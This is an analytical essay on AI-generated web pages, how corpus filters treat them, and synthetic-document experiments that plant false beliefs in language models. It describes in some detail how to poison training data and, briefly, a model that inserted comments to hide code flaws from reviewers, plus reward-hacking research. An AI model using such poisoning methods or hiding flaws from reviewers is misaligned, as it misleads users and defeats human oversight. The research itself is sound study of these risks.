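A typical score page has several hundred words of English and belongs to a commercial site that few important sites link to. All of these traits go with a higher machine-written share, so score pages are probably machine-written more often than the average page. However, detectors may be less reliable on score pages because they are templated. Open Pangram's false flags cluster within particular domains, which suggests that it sometimes reacts to a site's template instead of its writing.

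### Why other estimates differ

Three other studies give quite different numbers. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, an essay from the Pew Research Center, randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled websites as they first appeared in the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from Graphite, a marketing agency that works on search traffic, covers 55,400 dated articles from Common Crawl.

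| Study | What it counted | When | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages with at least 500 characters, all languages | August 2026 crawl | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 crawl | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 crawl | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 crawl | 35% |
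| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites, one page each | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists, mostly AI | Early 2026 | 50% |

#### Stock and flow

Pew's two figures come from the same crawl, but the 10 percent is for all pages and the 35 percent is for pages newer than ChatGPT. The overall figure is lower because the crawl includes many older pages. If the detector flags 35 percent of newer pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of older ones, an overall figure of 10 percent implies that about a quarter of the crawl is newer than ChatGPT.

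This is a rough guide at best. Pew Research Center notes that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date and that these are not a random subset. Articles and blog posts probably have dates more often than shop pages, and may also be more likely to contain AI text.

Graphite also measured the machine-written share of new articles, which reached 36 percent a year after ChatGPT's launch and 48 percent after two years, and has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* took this as a sign that AI writing had levelled off. That may be true of new articles, but each crawl can still raise the archive's machine-written share as long as half of new articles are machine-written and only a quarter of the archive is.

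The archive's share has been growing almost twice as fast since January 2025, whereas a flat flow alone would make it rise fairly steadily and eventually slow. One likely explanation is that AI text has spread to pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product descriptions and the sites of small businesses. The fast growth at the edge of the link network fits this. Another possibility is that the detector's error rates have kept changing and that some of the growth in the model's estimates is due to this change.

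#### Pages, sites and articles

Dolezal and colleagues took one page per host, so a site with 900 score pages counts once in their data instead of 900 times, as it would in a count of pages. Their 35 percent is the share of new sites that use AI and doesn't measure how much text each one adds. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) also counts sites and finds that 20.9 percent of those in recent crawls are mostly machine-written.

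Graphite's sample is narrower than the others. It includes only pages of at least 100 words that have an article label in their code and that Graphite's software classifies as articles or lists. Search Engine Journal's *1 In 10 Webpages Shows Signs Of AI Authorship, Pew Reports* points out that Pew's sample also includes forums, home pages and category pages, where people have less reason to use AI.

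#### The same detector with different results

The largest unexplained gap is between the estimates from Pew and Visokay's team. Both used Open Pangram on English pages from Common Crawl, one month apart, but Pew got 10 percent and Visokay's team got 33 percent.

Some of the difference comes from short pages, which Pew counted and Visokay's team did not. If about 42 percent of English pages are too short for the team to count and none of those contain AI text, then 33 percent of the longer pages is 19 percent of all English pages. Visokay's team calculates that its detector would flag 13 to 19 percent of pages if the team counted pages as Pew did. Pew's result of 10 percent is below that range, although the team writes that the range "brackets" it.

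Pew's cut-off may account for much of the rest. The same detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT in Pew's study and 4.5 percent in the other. Pew's cut-off evidently produces fewer false positives, but it probably also misses more machine-written text. Pew gave the detector the full body text of each page, so menus and footers may have diluted some machine-written passages. Neither Pew nor Dolezal's team corrected its totals for detector errors.

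The two teams agree more on which types of sites have more AI text than on how much there is overall. In Pew's samples from 2026, about 9 percent of .com pages showed signs of AI, compared with 5 percent of .org pages and 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages.

All four studies used some version of Pangram, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be. Graphite averaged Pangram's results with those of two other detectors. Pangram gave credits or a grant to Visokay's and Dolezal's teams, and both teams say the company had no part in their research decisions. In its own tests, Graphite measured average error rates below 2 percent, but the test articles were unedited model output, which is easier to detect than text a person has edited.

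Common Crawl also misses part of the web. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* reports that some paywalled sites block Common Crawl's crawler, which would make human writing look scarcer than it is. This matters less for training data, because a developer who relies on Common Crawl doesn't get those pages either.

### Pages about AI

None of these four studies sorts its pages by subject, so the average of 24 percent could be far off for pages about AI. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which used a strict threshold to measure machine-written comments on Reddit, found that the share varied by type of community. The highest shares in 2023 ranged from 1.3 percent in a forum on politics to 8.5 percent in one for teenagers. The study has no category for discussions of AI, and comments differ from web pages in many ways.

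*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting the text about AI. To train a model on a corpus with little discussion of AI, Tice and colleagues ran a keyword list over DCLM, an open collection of web text. The list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, or about 46 billion of 500 billion tokens. It was broad enough to catch fictional machines such as HAL 9000, so 9.3 percent is best read as a rough upper figure for text about AI. Forecasts make up an unknown share of that text.

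There is little evidence about the accuracy of forecast pages either. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their sampled sites and found no significant link between the amount of AI text in a month's sample and the rate of false claims. But they had told the model that extracted the claims to leave out predictions.

There appears to be no published count of forecast pages in Common Crawl or any other open corpus. Such pages almost certainly make up a tiny share of all training text, but they may still matter.

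### A tiny share of the corpus can be most of a topic

Suppose that 100 sites each publish 900 score pages, one per occupation, and that each page has 500 tokens. That makes 45 million tokens. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, their share is

$$\frac{100 \times 900 \times 500}{15{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.000003 = 0.0003\%$$

The *topic share*, which is the machine-written share of the text on one question, can be much larger. Each occupation gets 100 of these pages, or 50,000 tokens. If people have written 20 articles of 1,000 tokens each about AI's effect on actuaries, and a model wrote all of the score pages, the topic share is

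$$\frac{50{,}000}{50{,}000 + 20{,}000} \approx 71\%$$

For software developers, people might have written 5,000 such articles, so the same 100 score pages would make up only 1 percent of the text. Score pages could therefore be most of the text about obscure occupations but very little of the text about the ones that journalists cover. In this example, they make up most of the text about any occupation with fewer than 50 articles written by people.

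These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. At this length, the seven sites with pages on actuaries in the earlier comparison would supply only 3,500 tokens, fewer than four ordinary articles would. The calculation also assumes that every page passes a developer's filters, which is unlikely for text that repeats the same template hundreds of times.

Researchers could replace the guesses with figures for an open corpus by picking a few dozen occupations, collecting every passage that discusses AI's effect on each one, and estimating how many of those passages a model wrote. Even if that share were high, the machine-written passages might not have much influence on a later model's answers, because the model can also draw on general training text about insurance, accounting and automation.

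## Which machine-written pages survive corpus filtering

The example of 100 score sites included every page they published, but a developer's filters would drop some of those pages. Filtering lowers the machine-written share of a corpus only if it removes machine-written pages at a higher rate than other pages. Suppose 24 percent of pages contain AI text before filtering, as Visokay and colleagues estimate for the longer pages in Common Crawl. If the pages with AI text survive half as often as the rest, their share falls to 14 percent. If they survive twice as often, it rises to 39 percent.

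No one appears to have published a measurement of that ratio for ordinary machine-written pages. However, several groups have published their filters in full, and one experiment ran generated text through three of these pipelines.

### A score page in the FineWeb pipeline

FineWeb is an English corpus from the AI company Hugging Face. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers built the first, 15-trillion-token version from 96 Common Crawl archives. They tested their choices by training small models on different versions of the data and comparing the results.

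The pipeline first checks a page's address against a blocklist of adult sites. Trafilatura then extracts the main text from the page. Penedo's team found that Common Crawl's ready-made text versions kept too many menus and produced worse models. Next, the page must score at least 0.65 for English on a language classifier. An ordinary score page in English should pass all these steps.

Rules about form then removed pages with too much repetition or unusual proportions of words and symbols. This left about 36 trillion tokens, which deduplication reduced to 20 trillion. The last rules removed pages with placeholder text or curly brackets (a sign of computer code), pages where few lines end in punctuation, and pages made up mostly of very short lines. A score page that consists of a number, a table and some buttons could fail these last rules because its extracted text is a list of fragments,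 while a page with several paragraphs of explanation would probably pass.

None of these rules depends on whether a page is true or who wrote it. *FLUX* (2026), which describes a newer pipeline, notes that such rules cannot effectively remove text that is well formed but has little substance. Removing that text usually requires a quality classifier.

C4, built from a single 2019 crawl, drops every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. On a score page, an "8.0" on its own line would disappear, while a sentence that mentions the score would stay. Penedo's team found that this rule improved one benchmark more than any other C4 rule did, but left it out of FineWeb because it removed about 30 percent of all tokens. C4 also deduplicates three-line blocks rather than whole pages, as FineWeb does, so it can cut a template's fixed passages and keep the rest.

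DCLM, the collection that Tice and colleagues searched for text about AI, relies heavily on a quality classifier that scores pages by how closely they resemble a set of good examples.

### How MinHash finds near-copies

Comparing billions of pages with one another would take far too long, so FineWeb uses *MinHash*, which reduces each page to a short list of numbers and compares the lists.

The software splits each page into all its overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity $s$ of two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. A hash function assigns each sequence an effectively random number, always the same for the same sequence, and the software keeps only the lowest number on each page. Two pages have the same lowest number if they share the sequence with the lowest number across both pages, which happens with probability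 $s$.

FineWeb repeats this with 112 hash functions and arranges the results in 14 bands of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. The probability that one band agrees is $s^8$, so the probability that none of the 14 does is $(1-s^8)^{14}$, and

$$P(\text{match}) = 1-(1-s^8)^{14}$$

Penedo's team chose deduplication settings to catch pages with a similarity of at least 0.75. The chance of catching a pair of pages is 56 percent at a similarity of 0.7, 77 percent at 0.75 and 92 percent at 0.8.

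Now take two score pages of 500 words, each of which has 496 five-word sequences. Suppose first that they share one block of 300 words and nothing else. The block contains 296 sequences, so

$$s = \frac{296}{496+496-296} \approx 0.43 \qquad P(\text{match}) \approx 1.5\%$$

If the shared block has 450 words instead, it contains 446 sequences, and

$$s = \frac{446}{496+496-446} \approx 0.82 \qquad P(\text{match}) \approx 95\%$$

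Two pages with 60 percent of their words in common will almost always both survive deduplication, while two pages with 90 percent in common rarely will. But real templates scatter the words that change throughout the text, and each changed word alters up to five of the five-word sequences that deduplication compares, so real pages are less similar by this measure than their shared word count suggests.

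The result for a pair understates what happens to a large site, because each page has hundreds of others to match. FineWeb also joins matches into chains: if pages A and B both match page C, all three form one group, and the software keeps a single page from it at random. In the 300-word example, two pages match when, in the same band, all eight lowest numbers on both pages come from the shared block. The probability that a given page meets this condition in at least one band is

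$$1-\left(1-\left(\tfrac{296}{496}\right)^8\right)^{14} \approx 20\%$$

On a site with 900 such pages, where two fifths of each page is new, most pages that meet the condition will match another page, and deduplication will remove a little under a fifth of the site on average. With the crudest templates, where pages share 450 words, nearly every page falls into the same group of duplicates, and deduplication leaves only one or two.

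An earlier paper, *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), rates MinHash more highly, reporting that it "excels at finding templated documents". Its examples are software licences that differ only in the names and placeholder text that many sites repeat for search engines. Both resemble the 450-word case, so the findings do not really conflict.

Deduplication finds even fewer duplicates among pages that a model writes from scratch. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) describes a corpus of 159.6 million generated documents on science and mathematics, in which a MinHash check flagged less than 0.002 percent as near-copies. The check compared sequences twelve times as long as FineWeb's, so a single changed word altered far more of them, and the check would have missed many pages that FineWeb would count as duplicates.

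The web has plenty of machine-written pages that could end up in training data. *DeGenTWeb* describes 18 mostly machine-written sites that shared one advertising account and together had over 290,000 posts. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs. If a model wrote each post separately, deduplication would probably leave most of them.

### Repeats across crawls

FineWeb removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, so a score page that stays online for ten crawls can enter the corpus ten times. The Olmo 3 pipeline keeps only the latest copy.

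Penedo's team had first tried to deduplicate all 96 crawls together, beginning with the newest. This removed up to 90 percent of the text in the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens in total, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained on data with all the duplicates. To find out why, the team trained one model on the text that survived from a 2013 crawl and another on the text that had been removed from it. The model trained on the removed text was better. The surviving text had more advertisements and lists of keywords, apparently because good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later crawls.

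Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better models. The team suspects that most of the benefit comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of duplicate pages, and that removing small groups can do harm.

This choice doesn't necessarily favour score pages, since articles by people also stay online and enter the corpus several times. It raises the machine-written share of a topic only if the score pages last longer than the articles or get crawled more often. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the pipeline to many languages, deduplicates across all crawls within a language. It also records how many copies each page had and uses those counts to decide how often to repeat the page in training, so a widely copied forecast could regain some of its weight.

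### False text in three pipelines

Some opponents of AI run web services that feed crawlers generated text to waste their time or spoil training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected output from such services and ran it through reproductions of the FineWeb, C4 and DCLM pipelines. One service's output reads like normal technical writing, but when three members of the team checked 158 sampled texts, they found invented facts, broken logic or similar defects in about 70 percent.

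The table gives the share of each kind of text that survived all the steps of a pipeline.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent but false text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Incoherent text from a simple generator trained on web pages | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

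FineWeb and C4 kept a larger fraction of the false text than of real pages overall, but they discard pages that aren't in English, and only 28.1 percent of the unfiltered pages were. If all the surviving pages were English, about 31 percent of the English pages survived FineWeb and 54 percent survived C4. Both rates are higher than those for the false text, so the two pipelines reduced its share among English pages, though C4 did so only slightly.

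The filters removed most of the rejected false text because it failed a rule about the proportion of ordinary words, not because it was false. Genuine technical documentation fails that rule even more often. FineWeb kept 13 percent of the false text and only 0.3 percent of the genuine documentation. DCLM kept 0.1 percent of the false text, but this does not show that it recognises errors, because it rejects most text of every kind, including 98.8 percent of pages that had already passed FineWeb's filters.

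This evidence is indirect for score pages, because they are mostly plain prose about jobs and a rule that removes technical writing may not affect them. The range from 0.1 to 50.8 percent still shows that the same text can be nearly absent from one corpus and common in another, so a forecast page's chances of surviving depend heavily on which pipeline a developer uses.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for generated pages in the FineWeb corpus itself, which included crawls up to June 2025. They knew of 36 pages from one tool that Common Crawl had captured in two crawls, and they found one of them among more than 443 million FineWeb documents from the same crawls. The tool strings words together by simple statistics, and the page includes a phrase about the Red Sox playing "against the Dutch", but FineWeb's language filter rated it as English with a confidence of 0.985. When the team reproduced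 the pipeline, 3 percent of this tool's archived pages survived, so about one of the 36 would be expected to. One page is a small sample, but it is direct evidence that generated text can get from a website into a released corpus.

### What quality classifiers reward

A classifier might do better than fixed rules because it can respond to the content of a page. But developers usually train classifiers on a language model's judgments or on model-written examples, which could give machine-written prose an advantage.

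To build FineWeb-Edu, a smaller corpus of educational pages, Penedo's team had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a small classifier to predict these ratings and kept only pages that it scored at 3 or higher, about 8 percent of FineWeb. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), DCLM's classifier learned from good examples that included synthetic instructions and answers, as well as popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The negative examples were random web pages. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes text from "a sufficiently good language model" as a normal source of good examples for this kind of filter.

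Zhang's team tested both classifiers on the fluent false text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave it an average score of 1.21, slightly above the 1.14 for pages from FineWeb, and both averages are far below the cut-off of 3. DCLM's classifier put 42.6 percent of the false text above its threshold, but only 11.2 percent of real English pages from the unfiltered crawl. Almost none of the false text survived the full DCLM pipeline, so other steps must have removed most of the false text that scored above the threshold.

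These comparisons don't separate the effect of authorship from the effects of subject and genre, because the false text resembles documentation and the real pages cover all kinds of subjects. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) held the subject constant by having a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in an encyclopaedic style without changing the information. They scored both versions with three classifiers, and the rewritten versions scored higher on average with all three. With the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the average rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Depending on the classifier, roughly 5 to 7 percent of pages moved from below the cut-off to above it.

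This is the best available evidence that classifiers respond to style when the content stays the same. It doesn't show that they score prose higher because a machine wrote it, since a human editor who made the same changes might have raised the scores just as much. A fairer test would compare pages written by people and models on the same subjects and in the same style.

Some of the bias seems to come from the language model that supplied the ratings. Master's students who rated 100 pages by the same criteria scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the model did. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had picked pages whose scores changed a lot after rewriting, so the gap is probably smaller for typical pages.

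A classifier's training examples also affect which subjects survive filtering. *Gaperon* (2025) describes an experiment in which four classifiers ranked test questions hidden in a large web corpus, and concludes that a classifier's training data can strongly influence how many of those questions end up in the filtered corpus. Penedo's team found that FineWeb-Edu has more text on education and history than FineWeb and less on business, finance and law, which should make score pages less likely to survive. DCLM's classifier may rate them higher, because a page explaining in simple terms whether AI will replace actuaries somewhat resembles a Reddit explanation. Nobody has published scores for such pages from either classifier.

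This kind of bias can matter even for pages that would have passed the filter anyway. When developers repeat their highest-scoring pages, as Olmo 3's did, a higher score can make a page appear more often in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues did not test any commercial developer's filters, which could be better or worse than these. A company could add a detector for machine-written text, check facts or exclude small commercial sites, and outsiders would not know.

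### The case that it does little harm

Machine-written text may not make models worse, even if much of it survives filtering. Hugging Face studied this in 2024, when such text was much rarer than it is now. Its researchers had trained two small models on each of 96 crawls and noticed that the last few crawls gave strong results. To see whether AI text might be part of the reason, they counted phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's post about the corpus, reports that the frequency of these phrases was about the same in every crawl until early 2023 and then rose steeply.

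The researchers concluded that the synthetic text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help. They had no direct measure of how much synthetic text there was, and newer crawls differ from older ones in many other ways. They also warned that this result might not hold for much larger training runs.

Larger models may also need less protection from bad text in general. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) finds that filtering matters less as developers spend more computing power on training, and projects that unfiltered Common Crawl would eventually produce better models than the filtered versions it tested. In the paper's projections, this can take as many as 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, and filtering still matters when computing power is limited. The paper's data comes from before 2023, so it contains little AI text. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive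 Data Contamination?* (2026), a mathematical analysis, concludes that the spread of AI text need not make models worse.

These results are reassuring about general ability, but they provide little evidence about forecasts. Penedo's team judged its data by eight benchmarks, which cover areas such as common sense, understanding a situation and school science. A model that had learned an invented score for actuaries' exposure to AI could do just as well on all of them.

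## Experiments that plant beliefs with synthetic documents

If several hundred score pages that give actuaries an 8.0 get past a developer's filters, a model trained on them might repeat the number or ignore it. Researchers have studied this kind of learning by training models on documents that make false claims. If a model gives a false answer only after the training, the documents are the likely cause.

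The main method is *synthetic document finetuning*. A language model writes thousands of documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers continue training a finished model on them as if they were ordinary web text. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) described the method at Anthropic in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* and tested it on several commercial and open models. They count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in a wide range of situations, so stating the claim is not enough. Six months later, *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how firmly models hold the planted claims.

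### From one false fact to 40,000 documents

The researchers start with pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the usual oven temperature for cakes is 350°F in the true version and 450°F in the false one. In a pair about AI, the true version says that President Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate project, and the false version says that he announced a $5 billion project called Gateway.

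A language model then writes a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the false claim is true. The context gives the claim's background and consequences so that later documents don't contradict one another. For example, if gravity followed a different law, the documents would have to agree on whether a year is still the same length.

The model draws up a list of key facts from the universe context. For each fact, it lists kinds of documents that might mention it, such as news articles and textbooks, then plans, writes and revises individual documents. Wang's team first reported that revision greatly increased belief, but added a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts was not given the universe context, so some drafts were inconsistent with it. With the bug fixed, revision helped only modestly. Slocum's team later edited a set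 of poor documents to improve one quality at a time, and found that consistency and direct statements of the false fact mattered much more than realism.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how to vary the documents. Its pipeline combines 18 document types, six registers, three lengths and four ways of treating the fact, from stating it outright to mentioning it in passing. This allows 1,296 combinations per fact. A final edit removes hedges, much as some sites reuse Karpathy's scores without his caveats.

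For each fact, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents for one fact cost about 80 dollars.

### Testing whether the model believes it

Wang's team questioned the model directly, using multiple-choice and open questions. In a stricter test, they described both versions of the fact and asked the model which was more likely to be true.

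Slocum and colleagues added tasks that depend on the planted fact without mentioning it. They asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules for bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. They also challenged the planted fact directly. In one test, they told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact for four turns.

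The last kind of test uses a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to separate true statements from false ones based on a model's internal activity. After the training, ordinary probes usually classified the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, except for the most absurd claims. In a harder test, Slocum's team planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and trained probes to find any internal difference between the two groups that also held for claims left out of the probes' training.

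The results for 24 false facts depended mainly on how plausible each one was. The probe results in the table come from the harder test.

| Kind of false fact | Example | How well it held |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Survived most challenges; probes detected none |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Survived most challenges; probes missed three of five |
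| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Survived most challenges, but probes usually detected it |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under challenge, and probes usually detected it |

The success with recent events is partly an artefact. The researchers picked surprising true events, so the original model often rated the false versions as more plausible. The scoring also left out refusals and ambiguous answers.

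Still, the training did more than teach models to recite a sentence. When Slocum's team instead put the false fact in the model's instructions, the model used it in tasks but often dropped it when challenged. Extra reasoning rarely led the trained models to reject the false fact. A trained version of Qwen3-32B reasoned for up to about 1,200 tokens and changed its position in at most 10 percent of cases. In one transcript, it recalled that 350°F is common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

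Sutradhar and Roger used a different tool to examine a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The tool counts how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in the model's middle layers as it writes. A model trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact showed little sign of doubt about that fact, but still represented other false facts as false.

### Facts that contradict too much

The clearest failure to plant a belief involved gravity. Wang's team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, and the model used that law to solve a physics problem. But when given descriptions of both laws and asked to choose, it picked the correct inverse square law. Across all the planted claims, the less plausible ones scored lower on this test, which was the strictest.

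A model can also act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. Wang and colleagues planted the false claim that human reviewers always skip code below certain comments. Haiku nearly always recognised the claim as false in the strictest test, but when instructed to hide flaws in code, it sometimes added those comments. Asking a model whether a forecast is reliable could therefore fail to reveal that it still uses a number from the forecast when giving career advice.

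Slocum's team could partly predict which false facts training would implant. The probability the model assigned to the false answer before training explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most tests. Asking the model to rate each claim's plausibility worked less well.

Planting a belief doesn't always have the wider effect researchers want. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking, or gaming a task's scoring, as compatible with good behaviour. Training a model on them did not prevent the broader misconduct that followed when it learned to reward hack.

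### How many documents it takes

Slocum and colleagues compared training sets of 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Models usually began to adopt the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. Plausible facts scored well on direct questions by 10,000 documents, while egregious ones kept improving with more.

For some planted behaviours, such as a response to a hidden trigger phrase, the number of documents needed stays nearly constant as models grow. The same may be true of planted beliefs, since Slocum's team found that they were as strong or stronger in larger models, across model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters.

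The documents don't all have to be different. When the team kept the length of training fixed but used fewer documents several times each, the model's belief in the more plausible facts hardly changed. Its belief in the claim about code comments weakened more, with agreement on open questions falling from 80 to 50 percent when 2,000 documents replaced 40,000. Those 2,000 documents were still varied, so this doesn't show that repeating a single text thousands of times would work.

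### Repetition and paraphrase

A controlled experiment shows why a single wording may not be enough. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with facts such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then taught the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

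| Biographies in the training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One wording, fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

The model in the first row had memorised the biographies almost perfectly and could continue them word for word, but it couldn't answer questions about them. Probes showed that this was because, with one fixed text, the model could not retrieve a person's employer from the name alone and needed the birth date, home town and studies first. With varied texts, it connected the employer directly to the name.

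A templated page resembles the first row. If a site gives every score in the same wording and at the same point on the page, a model might learn to complete the page without being able to tell a user the score for actuaries.

Three results from the same experiment show that this protection is weaker than it looks. First, even the model trained on one wording answered 33 percent of questions about birth dates, which always came right after the name. Score pages often put the number right after the job title too. Second, when Allen-Zhu and Li included questions and answers about half of the people in pretraining, accuracy for the other half rose to 86.6 percent, even with one biography per person. Many score pages have a question as their title and the answer below. Third, varied biographies of some people made facts about the others easier to retrieve. Articles about AI and software developers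 could conceivably make facts from a templated page about actuaries easier to retrieve.

Pages that a language model writes from scratch each time are closer to the last row. Deduplication is also less likely to remove them, so the pages most likely to reach a corpus may also be the easiest to learn from.

Slocum's team found a similar effect of variety in a large modern model. They kept the total at 40,000 documents and changed only the number of different prompts used to generate them. With the fewest prompts, the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it produced much better results on tasks that required the model to reason from the planted fact. Paraphrases might therefore be enough to make a model repeat an exposure score, but the model would need more varied texts to use the score in a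 salary estimate or a career plan.

### Whether models discount unreliable sources

Learning less from sources that are often wrong could protect a model from false claims. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) showed that a model can, in principle, learn this way. The researchers gave famous people random aliases and trained a model on definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each with one of two meaningless tags. One tag marked definitions that always agreed with the rest of the training data, and the other marked definitions that never did. When later trained on new definitions, the model made more use of those with the reliable tag.

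The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models. On a more direct test, however, definitions with a tag the model had never seen did better than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a later part of the series that includes the biography experiment, reports that models can learn to favour websites rich in knowledge if the site's name precedes each training text.

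These experiments gave the model a consistent label for every source, which ordinary web text often lacks. Slocum and colleagues tested something closer to a normal page by rewriting their documents to attribute the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular. These changes made no clear difference to whether the model believed the claims. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. If the findings on attribution hold for forecasts, a model would be little more likely to believe a number from a respected institute than the same number from a site that sells survival plans.

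Other studies put the sources in the prompt, which is more relevant to live web search than to training. Their results are mixed:

- *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models prefer credible sources when texts conflict, but that repetition biases them.
- *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models do not change their answers more for reliable sources. A source's popularity had slightly more influence than its reliability, though both effects were tiny.
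- *The SMeL Test* (2025) told models to ignore an untrustworthy source when writing a summary, and none managed to keep it out entirely.
- *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models hints on multiple-choice questions with four options. Both moved towards the hint even when the prompt put its source at 25 percent accuracy, which is chance, or at zero.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, larger and more recent models were better at separating true claims from false ones, but no better at taking into account who made a claim.

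### Labels that call the text false

Slocum and colleagues also tried to prevent learning by putting a warning at the top of every document. One version stated that the document was synthetic and "inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also listed which parts were wrong, and another described the document as a fake from "Makebelievistan".

The warnings reduced the model's belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. When the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model pointed to the warning and recognised that the documents were false, but it apparently did not apply that judgment while learning from them.

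The team did succeed when it replaced the documents with chats whose instructions stated the false facts, labelled them as false and told the model to pretend they were true. After this training, the model no longer gave the false answers when the instructions were removed. Slocum's team suggests that the model learned to play a role without changing its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective in documents, which include web pages.

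*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests a subtler label, using training documents that describe Qwen3 as believing X "even though X is false". The model adopted harmless false beliefs moderately and harmful ones much less. When the statement appeared only in the prompt, the model did not adopt the belief at all.

A caveat on a score page is usually milder than these warnings. Typical caveats are that the score is a rough estimate or does not predict job losses, and the rest of the page still presents the number as informative. If a model learns to treat a plausible claim as true even when the whole text is labeled false, a mild caveat will probably not stop it from doing the same with a plausible score. The model might still learn to repeat the caveat along with the number, but none of these experiments measured that.

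### From planted facts to forecasts

A forecast for 2030 resembles the facts that are easiest to plant. The corpus contains no settled truth to contradict it, just as it contains none to contradict false events set after the model's training data ended. An exposure score of 8 for actuaries is also plausible, so a model has little basis for rejecting it. It seems to matter little that a machine wrote the page. Wang and colleagues compared synthetic documents with real articles about recent news, using the same number of tokens, and found that models learned about equally well from both.

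Forecast pages also disagree with each other, which is a more serious difference. All the documents in a planting experiment support the same claim, and inconsistent drafts worked worse. The scores for actuaries vary widely, so a model has no single number to learn. It could more easily learn what the pages have in common, such as the idea that office work is highly exposed. A model is more likely to reproduce the summary figures from Karpathy's chart exactly, because they are widely repeated. The planted facts were also statements about how things are or what has happened, while forecasts are about the future. A model might learn that some websites predict a certain date without giving that date as its own forecast.

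The amount of text also differs. In the earlier example of 100 score sites, each occupation gets 50,000 tokens, a twentieth of the million at which models began to adopt planted facts. A claim that appeared on all 90,000 pages would come with 45 million tokens of text, more than twice what Slocum's team used for one fact. But the team's documents were half of those in a short training run, while the score pages would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus.

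Such concentrated training has side effects that a small amount of similar text in a huge corpus might not have. Slocum's models sometimes brought up the planted subject where it didn't belong, although mixing in web pages made this less common. Sutradhar and Roger found that training a model on a single false fact made it worse at distinguishing real places and things from invented ones.

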